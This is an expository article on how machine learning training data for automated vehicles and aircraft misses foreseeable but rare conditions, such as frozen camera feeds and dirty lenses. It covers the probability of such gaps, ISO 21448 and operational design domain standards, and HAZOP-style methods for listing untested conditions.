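# Finding foreseeable but rare input conditions that training data leaves out

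## What is a foreseeable but rare condition, and why does training data leave it out?

Engineers build a machine learning system by collecting recorded examples and fitting a model to them, rather than by writing a rule for every situation. The model is most dependable on inputs that resemble the examples and least dependable on kinds of input that are missing from them. Some of these missing inputs were unpredictable, but any engineer on the project could have named many others at the start.

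Suppose a self-driving car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h with a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. A buffer in the camera's software stalls, and for half a second the perception model receives the same image fifteen times. Each frame is sharp, well exposed and the right size, so none looks wrong on its own. But the car covers about seven metres in that time, and a pedestrian who stands on the kerb in the image may now be in the road. Engineers call such input a stale feed, because it keeps arriving and the system treats it as current, but it describes an earlier moment.

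A foreseeable condition is an input condition that a competent engineer could name before deployment, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The frozen image qualifies, since anyone who has been on a video call has seen a picture freeze. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar failure in its example requirements for a driver-assistance system. If the GPS, camera or radar delivers no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the system must rely more on its other sensors, and if its confidence stays low, it must slow down and alert the driver. A half-second freeze is well past that limit, but the check might still miss it, because a repeated image may pass as valid data unless the system compares it with the one before.

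Models can also fail because of unforeseeable events, adversarial inputs and ordinary noise, which call for different remedies. An unforeseeable event is one that no competent person could have named in advance, though what counts as unforeseeable changes over time. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a survey by Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), gives the e-scooter as an example of something that counted as novel when it first appeared in traffic. An adversarial input is one built to make the model fail. How often it appears depends on an opponent's choices, so past drives are a poor guide to its frequency. Ordinary noise, such as the slight grain of a camera image at dusk, is in nearly every recording, so the model has had plenty of chances to learn it.

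"Rare" is relative to the amount of data. A condition that occurs on one drive in 10,000 will appear about once in a dataset of 10,000 drives, but a fleet of 100,000 cars making two drives a day will encounter it about twenty times daily.

Researchers mostly use the terms "edge case" and "corner case", but they use both inconsistently. Rahmani's survey reports one proposal under which an edge case has a single parameter at an extreme value, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines values that are each normal: moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases, uses nearly the opposite definition, placing them outside the normal operating parameters. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, apply the term to unexpected and possibly dangerous situations. Schmidt,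 Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give the clearest definition, which is that an input is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero. They object that older definitions rest on examples that people find difficult, and point out that one such scheme lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. One advantage of their definition is that a condition stops being a corner case once the team adds enough data on it. But the definition doesn't account for foreseeability, so it doesn't distinguish a frozen frame, which a team could have listed in advance, from an event nobody could have imagined.

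### States of the world, of the sensor and of data delivery

Foreseeable conditions fall into three kinds. The first is a state of the world, such as low sun, fog, spray from a lorry, or wet asphalt that absorbs the pulses of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by laser) and returns no echo. The sensors work as built, but the scene is hard to perceive.

A state of the sensor is a condition of the device or its housing. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tests a fair sample of these states for cameras, including dead pixels, dirt, condensation, ice, a broken lens, blur and missing colour correction. The experiments added each one to images in a driving simulator before the images reached the driving model. A drop in quality while the sensor keeps working is usually called sensor degradation.

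A state of data delivery concerns what happens between the sensor and the model. Input can arrive late, repeat, arrive out of order or stop. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list examples including timestamps that drift apart between sensors, misordered frames, a radar processor that sends an outdated list of objects, and a crashed driver program that halts the data. Data that updates slowly, such as maps, can also go stale. The requirements by Abbaspour and colleagues forbid full autonomous operation when the car has gone 24 hours without a map update, unless a stored map can confirm the car's permitted area. Delay between the model's output and the car's response also does harm. In early simulator runs, *AVFI* (2019) found that traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly when its tool inserted such delays.

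Possenti and colleagues sort their own list differently, by root cause, into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. Synergistic faults are interactions, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture in. Under that scheme, mud on the lens is environmental. But where a condition sits during recording matters more for explaining why the data lacks it, so the mud belongs with the sensor.

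### How the conditions drop out of the data

The most obvious reason training data leaves out rare conditions is that a team recording ordinary traffic will seldom encounter them. Rahmani and colleagues observe that common driving situations dominate the training sets for automated vehicles, so the systems end up optimised for routine driving.

The way data is collected makes rare conditions even rarer in training data. For example, a test driver stays in the depot during an ice storm because driving is dangerous. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list data that is too expensive or too dangerous to collect among the causes of a mismatch between training and use. Schmidt and colleagues note that Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, contains no adverse weather.

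Training data can leave out degraded sensor states because the team maintains its sensors well. A technician wipes the lenses every morning and replaces any camera that has developed dead pixels, because the team is paying for clean recordings, but customers' cars will not get this care. Faults in data delivery can be lost later, when the team cleans its data. A script that finds duplicated frames, gaps or mismatched timestamps will typically discard or repair the recording, so every feed in the dataset appears to arrive on time. Annotators may also reject images they cannot label.

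Each of these habits is sensible, but it is harder to say how much they remove than how they work. Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets on adverse driving conditions concentrate on weather and largely underrepresent compound faults and internal faults in hardware, calibration and firmware. Repair and cleaning would produce that pattern, but it could also arise because a team can drive out to find rain, while it has to wait for a sensor to fail.

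### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose a condition occurs on a fraction p of drives, and a team records n independent drives. Each drive lacks the condition with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, that is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, even though the expected number of occurrences is one. The chance of exactly one occurrence is also about 37%, leaving 26% for two or more.

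Collecting more drives is a slow way to fill the gap. The team needs roughly 30,000 drives to reduce the chance of absence to 5%, and even then it may get only a handful of examples. If engineers have written down fifty conditions of this rarity, they should expect 10,000 drives to lack about eighteen of them. Here p must be the condition's rate in the recordings, after wiping and deleting. If those habits make the condition ten times rarer in the data than on the road, the chance that 10,000 drives lack it rises to about 90%.

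Dataset sizes are usually given in frames, which hides how easily a dataset can miss a rare condition. A half-hour drive at ten frames a second yields 18,000 frames, so a million frames amount to about 56 drives. Suppose a lens smear lasts a whole drive and affects one drive in 10,000. The chance that it appears at all in those 56 drives is about 0.6%. Someone who treated the frames as independent would expect a hundred smeared frames and put the chance of finding none at e^−100, which is practically zero. If the smear does appear, it may affect 18,000 frames, but they all show the same smear on the same camera on the same afternoon, so for learning what dirt looks like, they are closer to one example than to 18,000.

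Drives are not fully independent either, because they share cars, a depot, a city and often a season. The calculation above is therefore somewhat optimistic.

### Why the held-out test set stays silent

The standard check on a trained model is a held-out test set. The team sets aside part of its data, say a fifth, trains the model on the rest, and measures its errors on the part it has not seen. This works if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the team's data. Hodge and colleagues call this belief the closed-world assumption and say developers often make it.

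If the 10,000 drives contain no frozen feed, then the model is neither trained on one in the 8,000 training drives nor tested on one in the 2,000 test drives. Its test score can be excellent, and accurate for the conditions that were recorded, but it doesn't measure how the model handles a frozen feed. A larger test set from the same fleet, cleaned by the same script, would leave out the same conditions.

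Even if cleaning removes nothing, a test set of 2,000 drives has an 82% chance of containing no example of a condition that occurs in one drive in 10,000. If one drive does contain it and the model fails on it completely, the failure rate rises by one drive in 2,000, or 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to put down to chance. Splitting the data by frame instead of by drive makes the problem worse, because frames from the one drive with a smeared lens then land in both the training and test sets. The model can do well on the smear it trained on, which makes it look as though it can handle dirty lenses in general.

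Hodge and colleagues describe this gap in terms of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, so the makers never claimed that the car would handle it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. Finding such gaps within the ODD requires a source of conditions other than the recordings, and the obvious candidate is a list that engineers draw up from what they know.

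### ISO 21448 and its four areas

A car industry standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), gives such lists a formal role. It complements ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, which deals with faults, where a component breaks or a program malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). These hazards arise when a particular circumstance exposes a weakness in the system, such as an incomplete specification or sensors and algorithms that don't perform well enough. The standard calls this circumstance a triggering condition. The specification that preceded the standard (ISO, 2019) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway.

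Low sun is a triggering condition by this definition. A feed that freezes because a driver program crashed is a fault, so it falls under ISO 26262, as do most kinds of sensor damage. Possenti and colleagues draw the same boundary, separating hardware, calibration and software from the environment. The model receives the same fifteen images whichever standard applies. If a company divides its safety work along this boundary, each group could easily leave the training data to the other.

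ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions, whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, but for unknown ones they must show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). An unknown hazardous scenario usually becomes known when it turns up during validation, and developers can then treat it like any other known hazard, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake.

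Enumeration does the same thing earlier and more cheaply, and it can shrink Area 3. When an engineer lists and tests "camera feed frozen for 500 ms", the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 if the car mishandles it, or from Area 4 to Area 1 if the car copes. Listing and testing a scenario doesn't make the car safer. To move the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1, somebody has to change the design, collect or simulate the missing data, or forbid operation in that condition.

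*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe and unknown. That describes what the model has seen, whereas ISO's division concerns what the developers know. The difference matters for foreseeable but rare conditions, which may have been on an engineer's list for years without appearing in anyone's data. Such a condition belongs in Area 2 and may have a requirement attached, but the model is as unprepared for it as for anything in Area 3.

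It is uncertain how far a list can shrink Area 3. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard's own list of scenario factors is not exhaustive. It suggests that experts explaining why a lidar misses objects might name occlusion, reflection and objects cut off at the edge of view, but overlook traffic density. New conditions also emerge after the list is finished. Methods for deriving conditions that nobody has recorded can extend the list. But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard gives no measure of how large the set of hazardous scenarios is, and only suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk. A team can therefore count the scenarios it has moved out of Area 3 without knowing what share of Area 3 they made up. For events that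 nobody would have thought to write down, it must rely on long testing and on statistical rules for when to stop.

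## How is the intended operating range written down?

A list of foreseeable conditions naturally starts with the operational design domain (ODD), because a team must state where its system should work before anyone can check whether the training data covers those conditions. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams. The driver can switch it on only on an Autobahn with at least two lanes, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with visible lane markings and no tunnel. It hands control back to the driver if it encounters heavy rain, heavy fog, a snowstorm or a construction site. All of these conditions except the car's own speed describe the road, the traffic or the weather.

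### From attributes to a statement of the range

To write an operational design domain (ODD), engineers choose the attributes that matter, such as road type or rainfall, and give each one a set or range of possible values. They then state which values and combinations of values the system should handle. While running, the system compares current conditions with that statement.

Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, gives an example with two attributes. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and time of day can be day or night. Pairing each road type with each time of day gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and a car on a regional road by day is in exactly one of them. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) starts from the full set of conditions and uses it to define the related terms formally.

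Suppose the maker trusts the system on all three road types by day, but only on motorways at night. The ODD then contains four of the six combinations of road type and time of day. A checklist with one line per value can't express this, because all three road types and both times of day would be ticked, which would permit all six combinations.

The number of combinations grows quickly once the attributes become realistic. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883:2020, lists seven road types and thirteen wind strengths. It also lists five grades of rain, three of snow, five kinds of airborne particles and seven road-surface conditions such as ice or standing water, and any of these four attributes can also be absent. With three levels of light and three of cloud, the total is 7 × 13 ×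 6 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 3 × 3, or 943,488 combinations from eight attributes. Many are impossible, such as a cloudburst under a clear sky. But even if nine in ten were impossible, about 94,000 would remain, and a team with 10,000 recorded drives could not expect to have seen most of them.

Nobody writes out that many lines, so an ODD consists of rules. Khastgir gives the same sample ODD as a table and as structured text, because the text can include exceptions that the table omits. One exception in the sample excludes motorways when it rains. A rule can also make one value depend on another. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

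Under both standards, a maker who includes a broad attribute in the ODD also accepts every condition within it. If the ODD allows "rainfall", it allows a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour. If the system can cope only with light rain, the ODD needs to state that limit, which ISO 34503 sets at 2.5 mm an hour.

Readers of an ODD also need to know how to treat attribute values it doesn't mention. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for the car industry, distinguishes two modes in the concept paper for its OpenODD format. In permissive mode the ODD includes unmentioned values, and in restrictive mode it excludes them. The paper uses lane width to show the danger of permissive mode. An ODD that doesn't mention lane width would cover lanes 1.5 metres wide, which few ordinary cars could use.

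Restrictive mode excludes forgotten conditions only if the underlying taxonomy contains the relevant attributes. If lens dirt is not an attribute, for example, a restrictive ODD doesn't exclude dirty lenses. ASAM therefore treats an ODD as complete only relative to a chosen taxonomy, and accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024) decide what to allow by starting with the whole range of conditions and removing the unsafe parts. Shakeri's slides give an example based on a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which permits speeds of up to 130 km/h and requires a car at that speed to detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres. The engineer works out how far a given set of sensors can detect in each condition. The resulting ODD bars a car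 with only a camera from driving at 130 km/h at night.

The sensors affect the ODD here only through their type. Dirt could also reduce a camera's range to less than 150 metres in full daylight. The same reasoning would then call for a lower speed limit, but the ODD would include one only if an engineer had thought of dirt.

### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

The standards use four easily confused terms. This example applies them to the six combinations above, for an operator who wants to run a shuttle on regional and rural roads at all hours.

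| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain (OD) | Any set of operating conditions, real or artificial | All six combinations |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for which the makers designed the system | Motorways at all hours, other roads by day |
| Target operational domain (TOD) | The conditions in which people expect the system to operate | Regional and rural roads at all hours |
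| Current operational domain (COD) | The conditions around the vehicle now | A regional road at night |

The shuttle in the last row is where its operator wants it but outside the conditions its makers designed it for. ISO 34503 requires extra safety measures when the target domain is larger than the ODD, but it is less clear about which is usually larger. The same clause describes the target domain as often larger, then states that the ODD of a deployed system is expected to contain the whole target domain, and finally allows for either to be larger.

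The meaning of "operational domain" also varies between documents. In ASAM's concept paper, it is the world as it actually is. European aviation guidance uses the term for the operating conditions of a whole system and reserves "ODD" for those of the system's machine learning component. Shakeri warns against defining the operational domain as the sum of all conditions that vehicles have met, because this leaves out conditions that no vehicle has met yet.

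While driving, the system must detect when it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), early enough to act. ISO 34503 allows it to stop the car safely, ask a person to take over, or continue in a reduced-capability mode. An ODD boundary can include a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

This comparison can be wrong if the car's information about its surroundings is inaccurate or out of date. Khastgir's specification mentions systems that receive some attribute values from sensors outside the vehicle. If a roadside station reports 2 mm of rain an hour to a car approved only for light rain, and the link then stalls, the car keeps that value. Ten minutes later it may be pouring, but the check still uses 2 mm and wrongly finds the car inside its ODD.

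### Sensor condition and late data in the standards

PAS 1883:2020, which the British Standards Institution published in August 2020, divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are traffic and the vehicle itself. ISO 34503, published in August 2023, keeps this structure and adds rules for writing an operational design domain (ODD).

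ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a format that software can read, on 3 April 2025. A team can write its ODD in YAML (a plain-text data format), in a spreadsheet or in a language for describing test scenarios, and convert between them. The same model covers the current and target domains, so a program can compare them with the ODD. Teams can also use the attributes as search tags for test scenarios.

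The international standard ISO 34503 had superseded much of the British standard PAS 1883, so BSI (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the international one. According to the scope in *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide adds detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over space and time, and extends the attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

None of the three branches in PAS 1883:2020 has an attribute for the state of the vehicle's own sensors, such as a dead pixel or a fogged-up windscreen in front of the camera. The specification treats the sensor as something that conditions act on, noting that weather can affect "sensor fidelity". For the vehicle itself, it requires a speed. A note adds that makers may list driving abilities, such as changing lanes, to define a reduced mode after an "internal system fault". So a fault can be the reason for a restriction,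 but the taxonomy has no place to describe which fault it is or how bad it is.

ISO 34503 keeps the same three branches and covers the inside of the vehicle in an annex on "operational design conditions". The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. *Road Vehicles* refers to these matters as constraints on the system "apart from the ODD". *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* proposes replacing the ODD with operational design conditions, on the grounds that the vehicle's internal status is key to whether automated driving is safe.

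PAS 1883:2020 only partly covers late and lost data. Its connectivity attribute has two parts, communication (with other vehicles or with infrastructure) and satellite positioning. The commentary describes data quality and latency as essential for systems that depend on outside signals, but the attributes only identify the type of link or satellite system, and the suggested sub-attributes are signal strength and interference. A maker can write "4G" or "GPS" but has no ready-made entry for a position that is two seconds old. The specification does cover lost positioning as a feature of places, since its zones include areas where tall buildings block the signal.

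Connectivity, as the specification defines it, covers only links between the vehicle and the outside world. It doesn't include internal links between a sensor and the vehicle's software, such as the one in the first section's frozen camera example.

Both standards let makers add attributes, so an ODD can name both kinds of condition. But the printed headings alone would not prompt a maker to include them. ISO 34503 requires the maker to place each new attribute properly in the hierarchy, justify it and provide an objective way to measure it.

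A maker might require that the newest camera frame be no more than 100 milliseconds old. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres in that time. Measuring such a condition is the hard part. If the software timestamps each frame on arrival, fifteen copies of one image get fresh timestamps and pass the check, so the timestamp must record when the image was captured. To limit dirt on the lens, the maker would need a detector that estimates how much of the lens is covered, and evidence that the estimate is right.

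Listing an attribute in the ODD is worth the effort because the team must then decide how to handle it. If a dirty lens is inside the range, the team needs data and tests for it. If it is outside, the car must detect it and stop driving itself. When the attribute is missing, the team can overlook both requirements.

### Turning the range into data requirements

The ODD mainly limits how an ordinary program is used, but for a learned component it also determines what data the developers should collect. In its machine learning guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the learned component, because a description that suits an aircraft system is too coarse for choosing training images. EASA describes the ODD as "a framework for the selection, collection, preparation of the data" and for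 monitoring the data in service.

Developers largely decide for themselves how to write down the intended operating range. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties of these domains but gives no format or method for defining them. An industry guideline, ED-324/ARP6983, should describe more of the process. In August 2025 the committee drafting it, SAE G-34 / EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was aiming to publish it in June 2026. The corresponding document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), covers the safety of AI components, including their datasets.

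In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) applied the draft aviation guideline to a real case, a detector that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. They began with six parameters that describe the geometry of a landing.

| Parameter | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
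| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They then narrowed the task to what a detector could plausibly do. The runway must have the standard striped markings at its start, be the only one the aircraft is lined up to approach, and be fully visible in the image. Such restrictions are sent back to the designers of the whole system, who have to accept them or change the design.

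At this point the ODD for the detector was still the infinite set of images a camera might record during a landing. Nobody can check a dataset against that, so the team translated it into properties of images. From the six ranges and the camera's focal length, they could calculate where a runway can appear in the image. Experts contributed further concepts. Weather became ranges of contrast and brightness, with a distribution that may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

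The result is a set of data quality requirements, such as completeness and representativeness, that the team can check by counting images. If the ODD extends to three nautical miles and the dataset has hardly any images from beyond two, the team can see the gap and fill it. Their dataset combines footage of real landings from YouTube with synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, so they may only need to render more images to fill a gap in distance or angle.

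This translation into image properties also helps with some sensor degradation. Condensation on the lens lowers contrast much as mist does, so a dataset that covers the full range of contrast offers some protection against condensation even if nobody listed it. The ODD also requires a fully visible runway, which excludes images where a smear hides part of it. But requirements on single images cannot detect a stale feed, because each frozen frame looks normal on its own.

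Cappi and colleagues write that a system's operational design domain (ODD) should detail types of sensor noise and has to cover all foreseeable situations, including abnormal ones, but their six parameters are purely geometric. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, instead build the ODD by sorting the kinds of data that a component can encounter in operation. They use these categories to derive requirements for the model and the surrounding system.

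An ODD can also assign probabilities to the inputs, and then omissions have a numerical effect. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs on which its response is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign, in which the learned component may fail at most twice in 10,000 flights. A lens smear that affected one flight in 10,000 and always hid the sign would account for half of the permitted failures. If the engineers left smears out when they estimated P(x), the formula would not count those failures.

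Pai avoids this case by assuming that the camera in his example is working, calibrated and stably mounted, and that it transmits the scene faithfully. This is a reasonable way to isolate one component, and a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system would normally cover camera failure separately. But that assessment usually treats the camera as either working or failed, and a slightly dirty camera that still delivers images can fit neither category.

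### Deriving the range from recorded data

So far, experts have defined the ODD and the data has had to match it. In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed deriving the ODD from data instead, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They observe that experts struggle to specify how attributes interact, especially where weather is involved, and that their ODDs are often incomplete as a result. The proposed method takes recorded operating conditions as examples of the ODD and draws a boundary around them.

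Each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are the attribute values, such as altitude and speed. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it combines the values αᵢ(x) of all these functions into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers choose what share of valid conditions they will tolerate excluding, say 10%, and the method uses held-out recordings to set the threshold to match.

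The method first combines near-identical records, so that an hour of unchanging flight doesn't count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. The width of each bell then depends on the distance to the nearest other recorded point. Where recordings are dense, the bells are wide enough to merge, while an isolated recording gets a much narrower one. If the team also has examples of conditions that must stay outside the range, the method shrinks the bells around them until the examples score below a set limit.

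The main test used two preliminary versions of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The researchers built an ODD from 622,110 recorded states for the version that handles vertical manoeuvres, and another from 385,925 states for the version that handles horizontal ones. They knew the true ODD of each version, so they could check the result on a million validation points.

The method's precision, the share of accepted points that are actually inside the ODD, stayed above 99% at every threshold. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. Recall, the share of points inside the ODD that the method accepts, was much lower because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the true ODD. At the calibrated threshold, it was 59% for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

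The method also did much better than the convex hull, a cruder way of enclosing data that uses the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In another experiment, the researchers declared one region of the vertical system's conditions off limits. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% when it was given examples from the region to exclude.

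The method excludes valid conditions missing from the recordings, as the recall figures show, and keeps unsafe conditions that the recordings contain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and offer the method as a support for expert work. They also drew their validation points from the same processes as the recordings, so the results don't show how well the method works when operating conditions differ from those in development.

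The objection is weaker for attributes that someone measures. Suppose the recordings include the age of each camera frame, and it is always about 33 milliseconds. A frame 500 milliseconds old would then lie far from every recorded point and get a very low score. A monitor using the score could raise an alarm, even though the score gives no information about how the model handles old frames. The missing data then restricts where the model can be used, which is inconvenient but safer than a gap nobody notices. However, a rare condition that was recorded only once gets a narrow bell, so a slightly different instance of it could easily fall outside.

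A data-derived ODD can also help a team find gaps in its data if the team has an expert-defined one to compare it with. In the collision-avoidance test, the valid points that the method rejected show where the recordings are sparse, and a team could use them to plan what to collect next.

The objection holds completely for attributes that nobody measures. If the recorded states consist of positions and speeds, a flight with a smeared camera lens has the same coordinates as a flight with a clean one, so it falls in the middle of the recorded points and gets a score close to 1. More recordings of the same attributes would only raise the score. Someone has to think of lens dirt and decide to record it before this method, or any written ODD, can account for it.

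## How do engineers derive conditions that nobody has recorded?

A team that lists conditions from memory will forget some, so safety engineers use procedures that supply prompts. One such procedure, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. Analysts combine each quantity that describes a section of pipe, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". They then ask what would happen if each resulting deviation, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", occurred. They therefore consider reverse flow even if nobody at the plant has ever seen it.

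### Applying guide words to the path of light

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision. They chose it over other hazard analyses because it works when analysts know little about the system at the start and its guide words give them ideas. Computer vision in general has no equivalent of a chemical plant's piping diagram, so the team modelled the flow of information. In their model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that causes the loss of information the algorithm needs.

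The team divided the path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. For example, the medium has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. Seven of the 17 guide words are standard ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). The team added five for space, such as "close/remote", and five for time, such as "early/late" and "before/after".

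One entry combines "no" with the texture of an object. The analysts first interpret the pair as an object without texture, such as a blank wall. Such an object looks uniform in the image. The hazard is that a stereo algorithm, which estimates distance by finding the same point in the images of two cameras, can't determine which points match. Most vision engineers would have thought of a blank wall anyway, but fewer would have thought of the entry that combines "where else" with the camera's aperture. In that entry, reflections between the lenses project the aperture's outline into the image, and the algorithm wrongly detects it as an object.

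The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 pairs. At least three team members worked through each location, and the team then compared the results. A pair counted as meaningful if any contributor found a sensible reading of it. Some pairs produced several entries, while others produced none because they made no sense, such as "close" applied to a camera's electronics. After a year of work and many discussions, the list had 947 entries.

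An analyst can find the stale feed with the same procedure. Suppose the analyst lists "frame delivery" as a parameter of the camera's electronics, which are designed to send the algorithm a new image every 33 milliseconds. Five of the guide words then give the following deviations.

| Guide word | Meaning | What the perception model receives |
|---|---|---|
| No | No frame arrives | Nothing |
| Late | A frame arrives after its time | An earlier scene, which the model treats as current |
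| As well as | An old frame arrives along with the new one | A repeated image |
| Part of | Only the top half of a frame arrives | An image that is blank or out of date at the bottom |
| Before/after | Frames arrive in the wrong order | Objects that seem to jump backwards |

When frames arrive "late", the software plans for a scene that has changed, as in the first section's frozen camera example. The analyst worked this out without a recording, and the entry already describes a test, in which engineers delay the frames by 500 milliseconds and see whether the car still brakes in time.

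### Checking three image datasets against the list

Zendel and colleagues also used their list to audit existing data. Six vision experts reviewed the 947 entries and set aside 552 that didn't apply to stereo vision and 106 that nobody could confirm from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three popular test datasets for at least one example of each. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows public roads recorded from a car.

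| Dataset | Image pairs | Entries found, out of 289 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if the three datasets had no entries in common, together they would contain only 167 of the 289, so at least 122 were in none of them. The missing entries included many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. KITTI's score was helped by its size, as it is much the largest dataset, and by the motion blur or windscreen reflections in some of its images. Removing those images would have lowered its score.

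To test whether the listed conditions matter, the experts outlined the affected area of each image and ran six stereo algorithms. A pixel counted as wrong if the algorithm misjudged the shift between the two images by more than two pixels. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in the whole images, depending on the algorithm and the dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same share of wrong pixels as the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the difference.

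This result shows that the marked areas are hard, but not that the list was needed to find them. Experts without guide words might have marked much the same areas if asked to point out the difficult ones. The six algorithms also predate deep learning. A trained network can use the surroundings to estimate the distance to a blank wall, so it may have different weak spots.

The audit also left out many timing conditions because the team, to keep the work manageable, assumed that both cameras take their pictures at the same instant and that the algorithm ignores earlier images. If two cameras sit 50 cm apart on a stationary car and the right-hand image is one frame (33 milliseconds) older than the left-hand one, a cyclist crossing the road at 18 km/h moves about 17 cm between the two images. Neither image has a visible fault, but the algorithm treats this movement as part of the normal shift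 between the two views, so a cyclist 20 metres away appears to be either 15 or 30 metres away, depending on the direction of travel.

### When camera and lidar degrade together

The KITTI results were the least reliable of the three because the correct distances in KITTI come from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces interfered with it. The scanner supplied a value for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the marked areas. This problem matters well beyond the audit because car makers often pair cameras with lidar in the hope that one will work when the other doesn't.

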